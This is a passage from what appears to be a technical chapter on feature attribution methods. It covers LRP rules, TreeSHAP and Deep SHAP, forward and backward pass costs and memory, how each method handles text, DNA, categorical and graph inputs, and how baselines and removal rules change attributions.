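Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors also makes the result depend on how the programmer groups the multiplications. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$, computing $x_1 x_2$ first gives the three inputs shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while computing $x_2 x_3$ first gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. AttnLRP, like DeepLIFT, therefore lacks implementation invariance.

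Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect a set of rules that a user can add to a transformer with little code. One marks certain quantities as constants and then runs an ordinary backward pass:

| Part of the network | What to treat as a constant |
|---|---|
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Normalisation | The divisor |
| GELU or SiLU | The factor that multiplies the input, such as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ in $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ |
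| Product of two activations | Half of the product |

RelP scores hidden components rather than input features. It estimates how the output would change if a component's activation were replaced with its activation on a second prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts about who gives an object to whom, comparing its estimates with the effects of actually replacing each activation. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The improvement varied between models and layer types, and the task is narrow, but the result shows that ordinary gradients in a deep transformer can be nearly useless for predicting the effect of a large change.

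The rules are still incomplete. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 conference paper, points out that earlier versions ignore positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, and so lose the credit that belongs to word order. Each new kind of layer also needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes rules for basic operations such as products and sums, so that any layer built from them works automatically. Captum's DeepLIFT code has moved toward the same approach.

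### Estimating Shapley values from the model's structure

Shapley values can be computed in more than one way. If the user has access to the model's internals, some methods are much faster than KernelSHAP.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values directly from the splits and leaf values of the model's trees. A leaf might return 0.9 for applicants with an income above 50,000, an age above 30 and no past default. If the applicant passes all three tests and the baseline fails all three, the leaf contributes its 0.9 only when all three features are set to the applicant's values, so they share it equally and each gets 0.3. In a 20-column table, the other 17 columns get nothing from this leaf because they cannot affect it. Since Shapley values add up across models, one can repeat this for every leaf of every tree and add the results.

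This requires processing three features per leaf instead of 1,048,576 masks. The running time of the standard TreeSHAP algorithm grows with the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, this is roughly 2 million steps, compared with about 6 billion comparisons for running all the masks through the trees. The result is exact for the chosen removal rule, but the user needs the trained trees. If a company offers its tree model only as an online service, the user has to use KernelSHAP or another sampling method.

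Deep SHAP, a method for neural networks, runs DeepLIFT once for each of several baselines and averages the attributions, according to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*. This gives Shapley values for a linearised version of the network and assumes that the features are independent. Deep SHAP needs everything that DeepLIFT needs, including a rule for every non-linear operation.

Despite its name, Deep SHAP can give results that differ from the Shapley values. In the running example with the baseline (0, 0), it gives (2/3, 1/3), the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, while the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Adding more baselines of the same kind would not close this gap, because it comes from the backward rules rather than from sampling error. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline, needs only gradient access. Without the random noise that Captum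 adds to the input, it also converges to (2/3, 1/3) in this example.

### A budget in forward and backward passes

The number of features determines which methods are computationally feasible. The table compares tabular data with 20 columns, an image with 100 patches and a prompt with 2,000 tokens. F stands for a forward pass and B for a backward pass.

| Method | 20 columns | 100 patches | 2,000 tokens |
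|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, AttnLRP | 1 F + 1 B | 1 F + 1 B | 1 F + 1 B |
| DeepLIFT, one baseline | 2 F + 1 B | 2 F + 1 B | 2 F + 1 B |
| Integrated gradients | 50 F + 50 B | 50 F + 50 B | 500 F + 500 B |
| Occlusion | 21 F | 101 F | 2,001 F |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 F | 5,000 F | 5,000 F |
| Sampled Shapley values, 100 runs per feature | 2,000 F | 10,000 F | 200,000 F |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 F | about $10^{30}$ F | about $10^{602}$ F |

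The row for integrated gradients assumes 50 steps for the tabular and image examples and 500 for the language model, but the right number depends on the completeness check. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* also shows the number of passes increasing with the number of steps for integrated gradients, and with the number of features for occlusion and sampled Shapley values. The user chooses how many samples LIME uses, but 5,000 are few for 2,000 tokens because the regression has to estimate 2,000 coefficients.

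A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the software computes gradients only for the input. Computing them for the weights as well, as in training, roughly doubles the backward pass's arithmetic. Attribution doesn't need the weights' gradients, so the user can switch them off.

Suppose the model for the table takes a millisecond per run. Sampled Shapley values then take 2 seconds and exact ones about 17 minutes. If the image model takes 10 milliseconds per run, its 10,000 runs take 100 seconds. These times are practical for a handful of predictions, and batching shortens them.

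The methods differ widely in computing time on the prompt. If each pass takes a tenth of a second, saliency takes 0.2 seconds, integrated gradients 100 seconds and occlusion about 200 seconds. Sampled Shapley values need 200,000 runs, which take about five and a half hours. On a hosted model, those runs could use up to 400 million prompt tokens for one explanation.

Using larger features solves most of this problem. Grouping the 2,000 tokens into 40 sentences cuts the number of runs to 4,000, which take less than seven minutes. According to *TokenShapley* (2025), ContextCite, which fits a linear model to a language model's responses, works mainly with sentences for this reason. The user learns which sentences mattered but not which words, though one can then split only the most important sentences into words.

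These figures assume that the target score is the log-probability of a fixed response, which takes one forward pass per mask. If the target score is text similarity, the model has to write a new response for every mask. A 300-token response takes about 300 successive steps, so the same number of masks takes much longer.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for components inside a language model. Replacing activations takes a separate forward pass for each component, while one backward pass scores all of them but may miss those that affect the output. One can combine the two by using a backward method to find a few dozen candidates and then removing them one at a time.

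### Memory

When running only a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again, so the software has to keep them until then. For large models, the memory this takes can be a tighter limit than computing time.

The memory needed to compute gradients grows with the length of the prompt. Take a language model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights occupy 16 gigabytes. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, one copy of a layer's activations takes $2{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2$ bytes, or 16 megabytes. Each layer has to keep about 18 times that in intermediate results for the backward pass. The total over 32 layers is roughly 9 gigabytes, so the model and its activations fit on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes. With 20,000 tokens,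 the activations alone need about 94 gigabytes, which is too much for an 80-gigabyte card.

Gradient checkpointing reduces this memory use. The software stores only the layer inputs, which total about half a gigabyte for the 2,000-token prompt, and recomputes the rest one layer at a time during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass of computation and leaves the gradient unchanged.

Attention weights can take up even more memory. Modern software usually avoids storing them, but rules that work on individual weights, such as AttnLRP's softmax rule, may need the complete table. With 32 attention heads per layer, the table takes up 8 gigabytes for 2,000 tokens. Its size grows with the square of the prompt's length, so 20,000 tokens would need about 800 gigabytes. A method that only treats the weights as constants can avoid storing the table by blocking the gradient to the quantities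 that determine them.

Integrated gradients need no more memory than saliency if the steps run one after another. Running 50 steps in one batch is faster but needs about 50 times the memory for activations. Captum's DeepLIFT always runs the input and the baseline together, which doubles the memory for activations. The exact amounts depend on the software, so it is sensible to measure peak memory for one explanation of the longest input before starting on a whole dataset.

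## What kind of input each method can handle

Even with full access to a model, a method works only if the input suits it. Integrated gradients, for example, requires blends of the baseline and the input, which exist for photographs but not for words.

### What each method does with the input

A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by any number, where the result is always in the collection. Pairs of real numbers form a vector space. Adding (2, 1) and (1, 3) gives (3, 4), and half of (2, 1) is (1, 0.5). English words do not form one, since neither "good" plus "film" nor half of "good" is a word.

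Integrated gradients need every blend $(1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x$ of two valid inputs $x'$ and $x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, to be valid too. Photographs meet this requirement, as do tables of incomes or temperatures. The requirement is weaker than being a vector space, which photographs don't quite form because doubling a bright photograph would push its pixels past the maximum brightness.

A valid blend can still be unrealistic. Mixing two photographs gives a double exposure, which is probably rare in the model's training data. Mixing a photograph with black is more realistic, since it gives a dim photograph that a camera could have taken.

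The running example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows what each method asks of the input:

| Method | Where it evaluates the model | What the input must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (2, 1) | Small changes to each number |
| DeepLIFT | (0, 0) and (2, 1) | Differences from the baseline |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line between them, such as (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5) | Meaningful inputs in between |
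| LIME, Shapley values | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) | Valid inputs with some features removed |

Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley values can be distorted by inputs that mix features of the actual input and the baseline, such as (2, 0), because some of these mixtures may not resemble anything in the training data. The same may be true of the points that integrated gradients uses along the line between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it runs the network only on the input and the baseline, and both can be real examples.

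A gradient also depends on the model's output at nearby inputs. The slope for $x_1$ at (2, 1) describes how the output changes as the input moves to points like (2.001, 1), so those points have to be meaningful inputs too. For DNA, such nearby points are not meaningful, as a later example shows.

### How the coding of a feature changes its attribution

Suppose a score rises by 3 points per degree Celsius, the temperature is 20 °C and the baseline is 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 68 and 50, and the score rises by 1.67 points per degree.

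| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | 1.67 |
| Gradient times input | 60 | 113 |
| Integrated gradients | 30 | 30 |

Sundararajan and Najmi use temperature to illustrate what they call affine scale invariance, the requirement that a feature's attribution not depend on its unit or zero point. Saliency lacks this property. The slope for a length in metres is 100 times the slope for the same length in centimetres, so ranking a table's columns by raw slope is meaningless unless the columns are first put on a common scale.

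Integrated gradients are safe from a change of units because a straight line stays straight. A nonlinear change bends it. In the running example, let the model receive the square of the first feature, $u = x_1^2$, and take the root itself:

$$y = \min(1,\; \sqrt{u} + x_2)$$

The input is now (4, 1) instead of (2, 1), and the model makes the same prediction as before. The points on the line from the baseline are $(4\alpha, \alpha)$, so the output stops rising when

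$$2\sqrt{\alpha} + \alpha = 1$$

This happens at $\alpha = 0.172$, when $\sqrt{u}$ has contributed 0.828 and $x_2$ has contributed 0.172. Squaring the first feature therefore changes the attribution from (0.667, 0.333) to (0.828, 0.172). The square root rises steeply at first, so the first feature contributes more of the total before the output levels off. Other powers of $x_1$ can produce any split between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

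Shapley values with a fixed baseline stay at (1/2, 1/2) because the scores at the four mixed inputs have not changed. They also stay the same under any recoding that gives each value of a feature its own code, as long as the recoding also applies to the baseline.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also still gives (2/3, 1/3) if the square root is treated as a separate unit. The root changes by 2 while $u$ changes by 4, so its multiplier is 1/2. The rest of the network has a multiplier of 1/3 as before, so $u$ gets $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. If the software has no rule for square roots and uses the ordinary slope of 1/4 instead, $u$ gets only 1/3 and the total falls to 2/3, which the completeness check would detect.

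Analysts often convert columns such as income to logarithms. Integrated gradients can give different attributions for log income and income in dollars, even if the two models make identical predictions. Neither result is wrong, but anyone who reports integrated gradients for a table should state how its columns are coded.

### Text: from embeddings to one score per token

For text, a gradient method returns one attribution for each number in a token's embedding. There may be 4,096 of these, and the user has to combine them into one score for the token.

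The usual way is to add them up. For token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, baseline embedding $e'_t$ and average slopes $\bar g_t$ along the path, the sum is

$$a_t = \sum_k (e_{t,k} - e'_{t,k})\,\bar g_{t,k}$$

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses this sum for a model that reads both text and images, and notes that the sum preserves completeness. To compare the two kinds of input, it then takes each token's absolute value as a share of the total. This discards the sign, so a token that lowers the score by 3 gets the same share as one that raises it by 3.

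The alternative is to take the length, or norm, of the list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose that one token has the attributions (3, −4) and another has (1, 1):

| Token | Attributions | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −4) | −1 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The sums show that the first token lowers the score and the second raises it, while the norms make the first token look far more important. Norms are never negative and don't add up to the change in the score.

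For integrated gradients, the sum is the better choice. A token's embedding values all change together along the path, and the sum is the part of the score's change that comes from this joint movement. The norm also depends on the arbitrary axes of the embedding space. For example, if a token moves by (1, 1) and the average slopes are (1, −1), the products are (1, −1), with a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the movement to (1.41, 0) and the slopes to (0, −1.41), so the products and their norm are all 0. The score is flat in the direction the token moves, and only the sum shows this in both cases.

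For plain gradients, the norm does have a clear meaning. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding could have, so it reflects sensitivity rather than contribution.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same sum at a hidden layer instead of at the embeddings, for models that write text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. In each round, the attributions add up to the score with the prompt minus the score with the prompt masked. But attention has already mixed information between tokens by that layer, so each score belongs to a position in the network and not strictly to the word at that position.

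### Embeddings that match no word

One can always interpolate between embeddings, but a vocabulary is finite, so a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a baseline usually matches no word. The network still returns a score and a gradient at that point, and neither shows that such inputs were absent from its training.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method starts at the input word and works towards the baseline:

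1. Among the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, choose one as the next stop.
2. Check each of its numbers. If a number lies outside the range between the word and the baseline, replace it with one a small step from the word towards the baseline.
3. Use the adjusted embedding as a point on the path, and repeat from the neighbour.
4. At each point, multiply every slope by the distance to the next point, and add up the products.

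Sanyal and Ren tested three language models from the BERT family on three collections of film reviews. One measure was the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when they replaced the 20% of words with the highest attributions with padding. For DistilBERT on one collection, it fell by 0.95 with integrated gradients and by 1.26 with their new method. The average distance from the path to the nearest word also fell, from 0.34 to 0.23. They report an improvement in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

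Staying near real words may not have caused the improvement. In the ninth combination, RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the path also came closer to real words, but the results got worse. Across all nine, the correlation between distance and quality averaged only 0.32. Choosing the next point on the path at random from the entire vocabulary worked surprisingly well. For DistilBERT on IMDB, it improved the result from −0.45 to −0.83, while the best version of the method reached −0.88.

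The new path also complicates the completeness check, because adding steps no longer brings the total closer to the right value. More steps lengthen the path by adding stops at other words, and Sanyal and Ren found that the error grew, so they had to insert midpoints between the existing stops instead. Three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

Two later methods take up the same problem:

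- *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that a path through other words can turn the sentence into one with a different meaning. It blends one word at a time with a mask token and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. By completeness, the sum for each word then equals the score with the word minus the score with the mask in its place. Occlusion gets that number from one extra forward pass.
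- Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another curved path near real words and report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures, for sentiment and question answering.

A model's training can also make the baseline end of the path more meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked tokens, and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent. The mask token appeared in the model's training, but an embedding halfway between a mask and a word still matches neither.

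### Integrated gradients near the zero embedding

Liu and colleagues examined the integrated gradients path in LLaMA-3.2, a current type of language model, using a sentence for which the model predicted that a person was "liberal". The gradient at the actual input pointed to "Columbia". Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gave most of the credit to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia".

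Liu and colleagues then plotted the gradients at separate points on the path. At 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. At intermediate points, the highest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The pattern resembled the ordinary gradient only near the actual input.

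Beyond this one example, they ran a benchmark on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and translating from German. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In the table, a more negative value is better. Fisher Scope, one of their own methods, takes the gradient in the direction that most changes the model's whole next-word distribution.

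| Model and task | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

Integrated gradients do much worse on the first two rows, match gradient times input on the third, and beat every other method on the fourth. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, integrated gradients and gradient times input nearly tied on both Gemma rows, but the gap remained on LLaMA-3.2 3B, at −0.77 against −1.32.

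Part of the problem may be that they combined the numbers by taking their norm. They used 20 steps from a baseline of zero. The normalisation example from the previous section, $y_1 = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ at (3, 4), shows why this could matter. Its slopes grow as the inputs shrink, and at 1% of the way from zero they are 100 times as large as at the input. Integrated gradients give 1.38 and −1.38 with 20 steps, and 2.26 and −2.26 with 200 steps. The sum is 0 both times, but the norm grows with the number of steps.

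The sum is also wrong. Real networks add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the output rises from 0 to 0.6 almost immediately after the baseline, and evenly spaced steps miss the rise. But unlike a list of norms, the sum can be tested with the completeness check. The total is 0 while the output changes by 0.6, so the user can see that something is wrong.

Results from other work on language models are mixed. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy inputs. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) got more plausible results by keeping the attention weights fixed at their values for the actual input. The scores were still too concentrated, but on the most recent token rather than the earliest ones. For a language model, then, it is worth comparing integrated gradients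 with gradient times input, and being suspicious of the scores if most of the credit goes to the first few tokens.

### DNA and other one-hot inputs

DNA is written with four letters, A, C, G and T, and networks usually receive it in one-hot form. Each position becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the others. A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0).

The four numbers add up to 1 in every real sequence, so training doesn't determine how the network behaves when they add up to anything else. But the gradient depends on that behaviour, because it measures the effect of raising one number while the other three stay fixed.

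Suppose that the gradient at one position is (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3). Now add this term to the network's output:

$$2\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The term is zero for every real sequence, so all predictions on DNA stay the same, but the gradient becomes (2.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3). The two networks therefore have different saliency maps.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four slopes:

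$$G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \tfrac14 \sum_b G_b$$

Both networks then give (0.5, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1). The valid inputs lie in the plane where the four numbers add up to 1, and the correction removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to this plane. The angle between the gradient and the plane shows how large that part is. It is 53 degrees for the first network and 83 degrees for the second.

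Large angles are common. In networks trained on artificial DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 30 degrees at about 20 to 40% of positions and above 60 degrees at about 5 to 15%. Networks trained on experimental data gave similar results. Larger random initial weights led to larger angles, which fits the idea that this part of the gradient is left over from initialisation.

The artificial sequences contained known patterns, so Majdandzic and colleagues could measure whether the correction helped. It consistently brought the maps closer to those patterns for saliency, integrated gradients and two related methods. The true patterns in experimental data are unknown, so there they compared each map with an average over 50 networks. This is weaker evidence because the networks may share errors. They recommend always applying the correction, which takes one line of code, but warn that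 it removes only this source of noise.

The correction affects methods that use the slope of a single letter, such as gradient times input, but not comparisons between letters. The estimated effect of replacing A with C is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ with the first gradient and $2.1 - 2.9 = -0.8$ with the second.

For integrated gradients, the effect of the gradient's arbitrary part depends on the path. A path from all zeros passes through (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which lies outside the plane where the four values sum to 1. A path from (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) stays in the plane, so the arbitrary part cancels in the sum of the four attributions at a position. But points along this path still mix bases at a single position, which no real sequence does. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* avoids such inputs by treating each point on the path as a set of probabilities. It draws complete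 sequences from these probabilities, runs the network on them and averages the gradients, so the network only receives valid DNA.

Another method, which biologists call *in silico* mutagenesis, avoids gradients by changing each letter to each of the three alternatives and running the model again each time. This takes $3L$ runs for a sequence of length $L$, which is why *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* uses gradients as an approximation. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that mutagenesis needs no correction because every input is a real sequence.

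*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* also subtracts the average from mutagenesis scores, which puts them on the same scale as corrected gradients. If changing an A has exactly the effects the gradient above predicts, the four scores are (0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.6). Their average is −0.5, and subtracting it gives (0.5, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1), the same as the corrected gradient.

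The problem persists in newer models. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) still lists these gradients as a source of noise. It also describes a second source that the correction can't remove. A network that predicts well can still have a jagged response to small input changes, which makes its gradients unstable.

Methods that treat DNA differently can disagree a lot. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) applied five methods to three DNA models that predict where certain proteins bind. Averaged over models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between two methods was 0.37, for mutagenesis and LIME, which both change the sequence and rerun the model. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 most important positions, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.49. By both measures, the closest agreement was between methods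 of the same family. A user who runs only one method can't tell how much of the result comes from the method.

### Categories and graphs

A table column such as "occupation" has the same problem as DNA. If nurse is 1, teacher is 2 and pilot is 3, a network will accept 1.5 and return a gradient, but the order is arbitrary. The integrated gradients path from nurse to pilot would pass through teacher, and renumbering the occupations would change that path. With one-hot coding or an embedding for each occupation, the gradient no longer depends on the order, and the attribution for occupation is the sum of the attributions for its columns or embedding dimensions.

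LIME and Shapley values have to treat the one-hot columns for a category, such as occupation, as a single feature. Removing only the "nurse" column would leave a nurse with no occupation, and mixing columns from two people could produce someone who is both a nurse and a pilot.

Some categories have a natural order. Geneticists often record a variant as the number of copies a person carries, which is 0, 1 or 2. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* uses the average genotype in the training data as the baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. No person carries 0.7 copies, but 0.7 is still a meaningful amount between 0 and 1, whereas 1.5 is not a meaningful midpoint between nurse and teacher when those jobs are coded as 1 and 2.

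A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Gradient methods can handle numerical properties of the nodes, such as an atom's charge, like any other numerical input. In the Earth-system models in *GNN-VIEW*, for example, the nodes hold physical measurements.

An edge is either present or absent. One can still compute a gradient by giving each edge a weight of 1 and asking how the score changes with the weight, but the answer depends on how the network uses it. Suppose a node takes the average of two neighbours with values 4 and 2, which is 3:

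- Deleting the edge to the first neighbour leaves an average of 2, a drop of 1.
- The slope of a weighted average with respect to that edge's weight is 0.5.
- If the software divides by a fixed count of two neighbours, the slope is 2.

Only the first number describes a change the graph allows. If the software stores only existing edges, absent edges also have no gradient, so the user can't learn what adding one would do.

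Removing an atom from a molecular graph also removes its bonds, and a ring with one carbon missing may not be a molecule that could exist. It is often better to remove a chemically meaningful group as a unit, or to replace it with another group that fits.

### What removal requires of the input

LIME and Shapley values don't do arithmetic on the input, but they need inputs that still make sense after a feature is removed. Deleting "film" from "The film was not good" leaves "The was not good", which is ungrammatical. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken grammar. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists this as a weakness of word deletion and suggests replacing each word with a plausible alternative from a language model. This keeps the sentence grammatical, but the attribution then compares the word with its replacement.

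Deleting a word also moves every later word one position forward, which changes its positional encoding. A placeholder keeps the positions fixed, as in the padding test by Liu and colleagues. However, the model may not treat the placeholder as a missing word, an issue that concerns the choice of removal rule.

Bau Lab also advises caution with LIME and SHAP on transformers, but overstates the problem by arguing that these methods assume an additive model, which transformers cannot represent. Shapley values do not require an additive model. The running example isn't additive, and its Shapley values are well defined. The risk is that separate scores leave out how words interact, which is true of every method here.

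For images, the user has to choose the patches, and with Shapley values this choice can change the total attribution of a region. If any one of three patches is enough for the model to recognise a dog, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the user merges the first two into one patch, the merged patch and the third each get 1/2, so the same part of the image now has an attribution of 1/2 instead of 2/3. With integrated gradients, the user can compute attributions for single pixels and add them up over any region afterwards, so the grouping doesn't change the result. The same applies to words that consist of several tokens.

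For tables, LIME needs information about the training data. Its software normally divides each numerical column into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training examples. It then draws new values from the distribution of the training data and records whether each one falls in the same range as the original. If an applicant earns 48,000 dollars and the range runs from 40,000 to 60,000, a new value of 59,000 counts as unchanged. The attribution therefore applies to "income between 40,000 and 60,000", not to the exact income.

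A perturbation method that divides numeric features into ranges and samples replacement values needs the boundaries of those ranges, the mean and spread of the values, and the frequency of each category. A user who can only query someone else's model has none of these. They can estimate them from a sample of their own inputs, but the ranges and replacement values will then reflect that sample, so two users with different samples can get different explanations of the same prediction.

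## How to choose a baseline or a removal rule

Saliency needs no stand-in for absent features, but integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all need one.

### How much the baseline matters

In the running example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with input (2, 1), changing the baseline changes every attribution:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
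|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the baseline (0.5, 0), the sum of the inputs goes from 0.5 to 3, and the output stops rising a fifth of the way along the path from the baseline to the input. The features change by 1.5 and 1, so their integrated gradients are 0.3 and 0.2. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, because changing either feature alone raises the output from 0.5 to 1. With the baseline (1, 1), the output is already at its maximum, so there is no increase to divide between the features.

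All six attributions are complete, so the completeness check can't detect a badly chosen baseline. It helps to run the model on the baseline and look at the score. If an image classifier gives the baseline a 90% probability of "dog" and a photograph 99%, the attributions for the photograph explain only the difference of 9 percentage points.

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the feature's average gradient by the difference between the two values, and replacing a feature with the same value can't change the model's score. For the input (2, 0.4), the second feature has a Shapley value of 0.2 with the baseline (0, 0). With the baseline (0, 0.4), it gets 0, and the first feature gets the entire 0.6 rise in the score.

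*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, integrated gradients do not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. In the article's medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, a baseline of zero attributes none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar, although that level would be fatal.

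A baseline is meant to give absent features zero attribution. This can fail when the value used to represent absence also carries information that the model uses.

### Hidden defaults

LIME has a baseline, but it is easy to overlook because users rarely set it. In the 2016 paper, removed superpixels are grey, but the LIME software by default fills each one with its own mean colour. A patch of clear blue sky then looks almost the same after removal, so it gets an attribution near zero even if the classifier relies on blue sky to recognise aeroplanes. Users can set a fixed colour instead and see whether the explanation changes.

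When LIME removes a feature from a table, it replaces a category with a different category and a number with one from a different range, according to Covert and colleagues. Suppose that 90% of loan applicants have a bank account, and that a model returns 1 for those who do and 0 for those who don't. For an applicant with an account, LIME always replaces "yes" with "no", so it compares the applicant with someone who has no account and gives the account an attribution of 1. A rule that copies the value from a random applicant draws "yes" 90% of the time, so it compares the applicant with the average applicant and gives the account an attribution of 0.1.

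The meaning of zero also depends on how the software preprocesses the input. Image classifiers usually subtract the average colour of the training images first, so a zero image is grey, not black, as Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) point out in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. In a table with standardised columns, zero is the average of each column.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) builds one of its baselines by replacing every token with token ID 0, which is padding in BERT's vocabulary but an exclamation mark in GPT-2's. For integrated gradients, the study gives its baseline only as Captum's default, so readers have to look up the software to learn what that baseline was.

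### Fixed baselines for images, tables and DNA

An all-zero baseline is simple and works well where zero is the background. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for handwritten digits, which are white strokes on black, but a photograph has no such background colour.

The mean is often a reasonable "typical" value in a table, but the mean of a yes/no column can be an impossible value such as 0.9, and the means of several columns may form a combination that no real case has. In images, a mean baseline only changes which pixels get no attribution even when they matter, from black ones to grey ones.

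Blurring a photograph removes detail but keeps its colours and layout, which fits most people's idea of missing visual information. A blurred baseline favours edges and texture, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Covert and colleagues add that blurring doesn't fully remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs, and their classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Attributions that use this baseline therefore can't explain about a third of the probability scale.

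A baseline of a single colour can't show the importance of pixels that already have that colour. Random noise avoids this problem because it has no fixed colour. However, some pixels in any one noise image match the photograph by chance, so attributions have to be averaged over several noise images. Noise is also unlike anything in the model's training data. Another option is to give each pixel the value farthest from its own. No pixel then matches the baseline, but the result resembles a photographic negative and still shows the object.

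*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared these choices on 1,000 photographs with a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the score falls. Uniform noise and an average over training images did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so how the baselines rank depends partly on whether the test and the attribution represent missing pixels the same way. The article does not identify a best baseline.

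For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with two kinds of reference. One fills every position with the average frequencies of the four letters. The other is a shuffled copy of the sequence, with the attributions averaged over several shuffles. Shuffling produces valid DNA with the same letters but breaks up the patterns that proteins bind to, so the attribution shows the effect of the letters' order. A shuffled copy is the wrong reference for testing whether the model relies on the overall share of G and C, because shuffling leaves that share unchanged.

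### Stand-ins for words

For language models, the usual baselines are an all-zero embedding, the average embedding, a padding token and a mask token. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested all four with integrated gradients on a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. In separate tests on tweets, film reviews and personal stories, they removed the highest-ranked words or kept only those words.

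Three of the four baselines gave about equal results, and the mask token was slightly but consistently worse. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero embedding because the model's score for it was closest to zero at most text lengths. They also left the start-of-text and end-of-text markers unchanged in the baseline so that these markers received no attribution.

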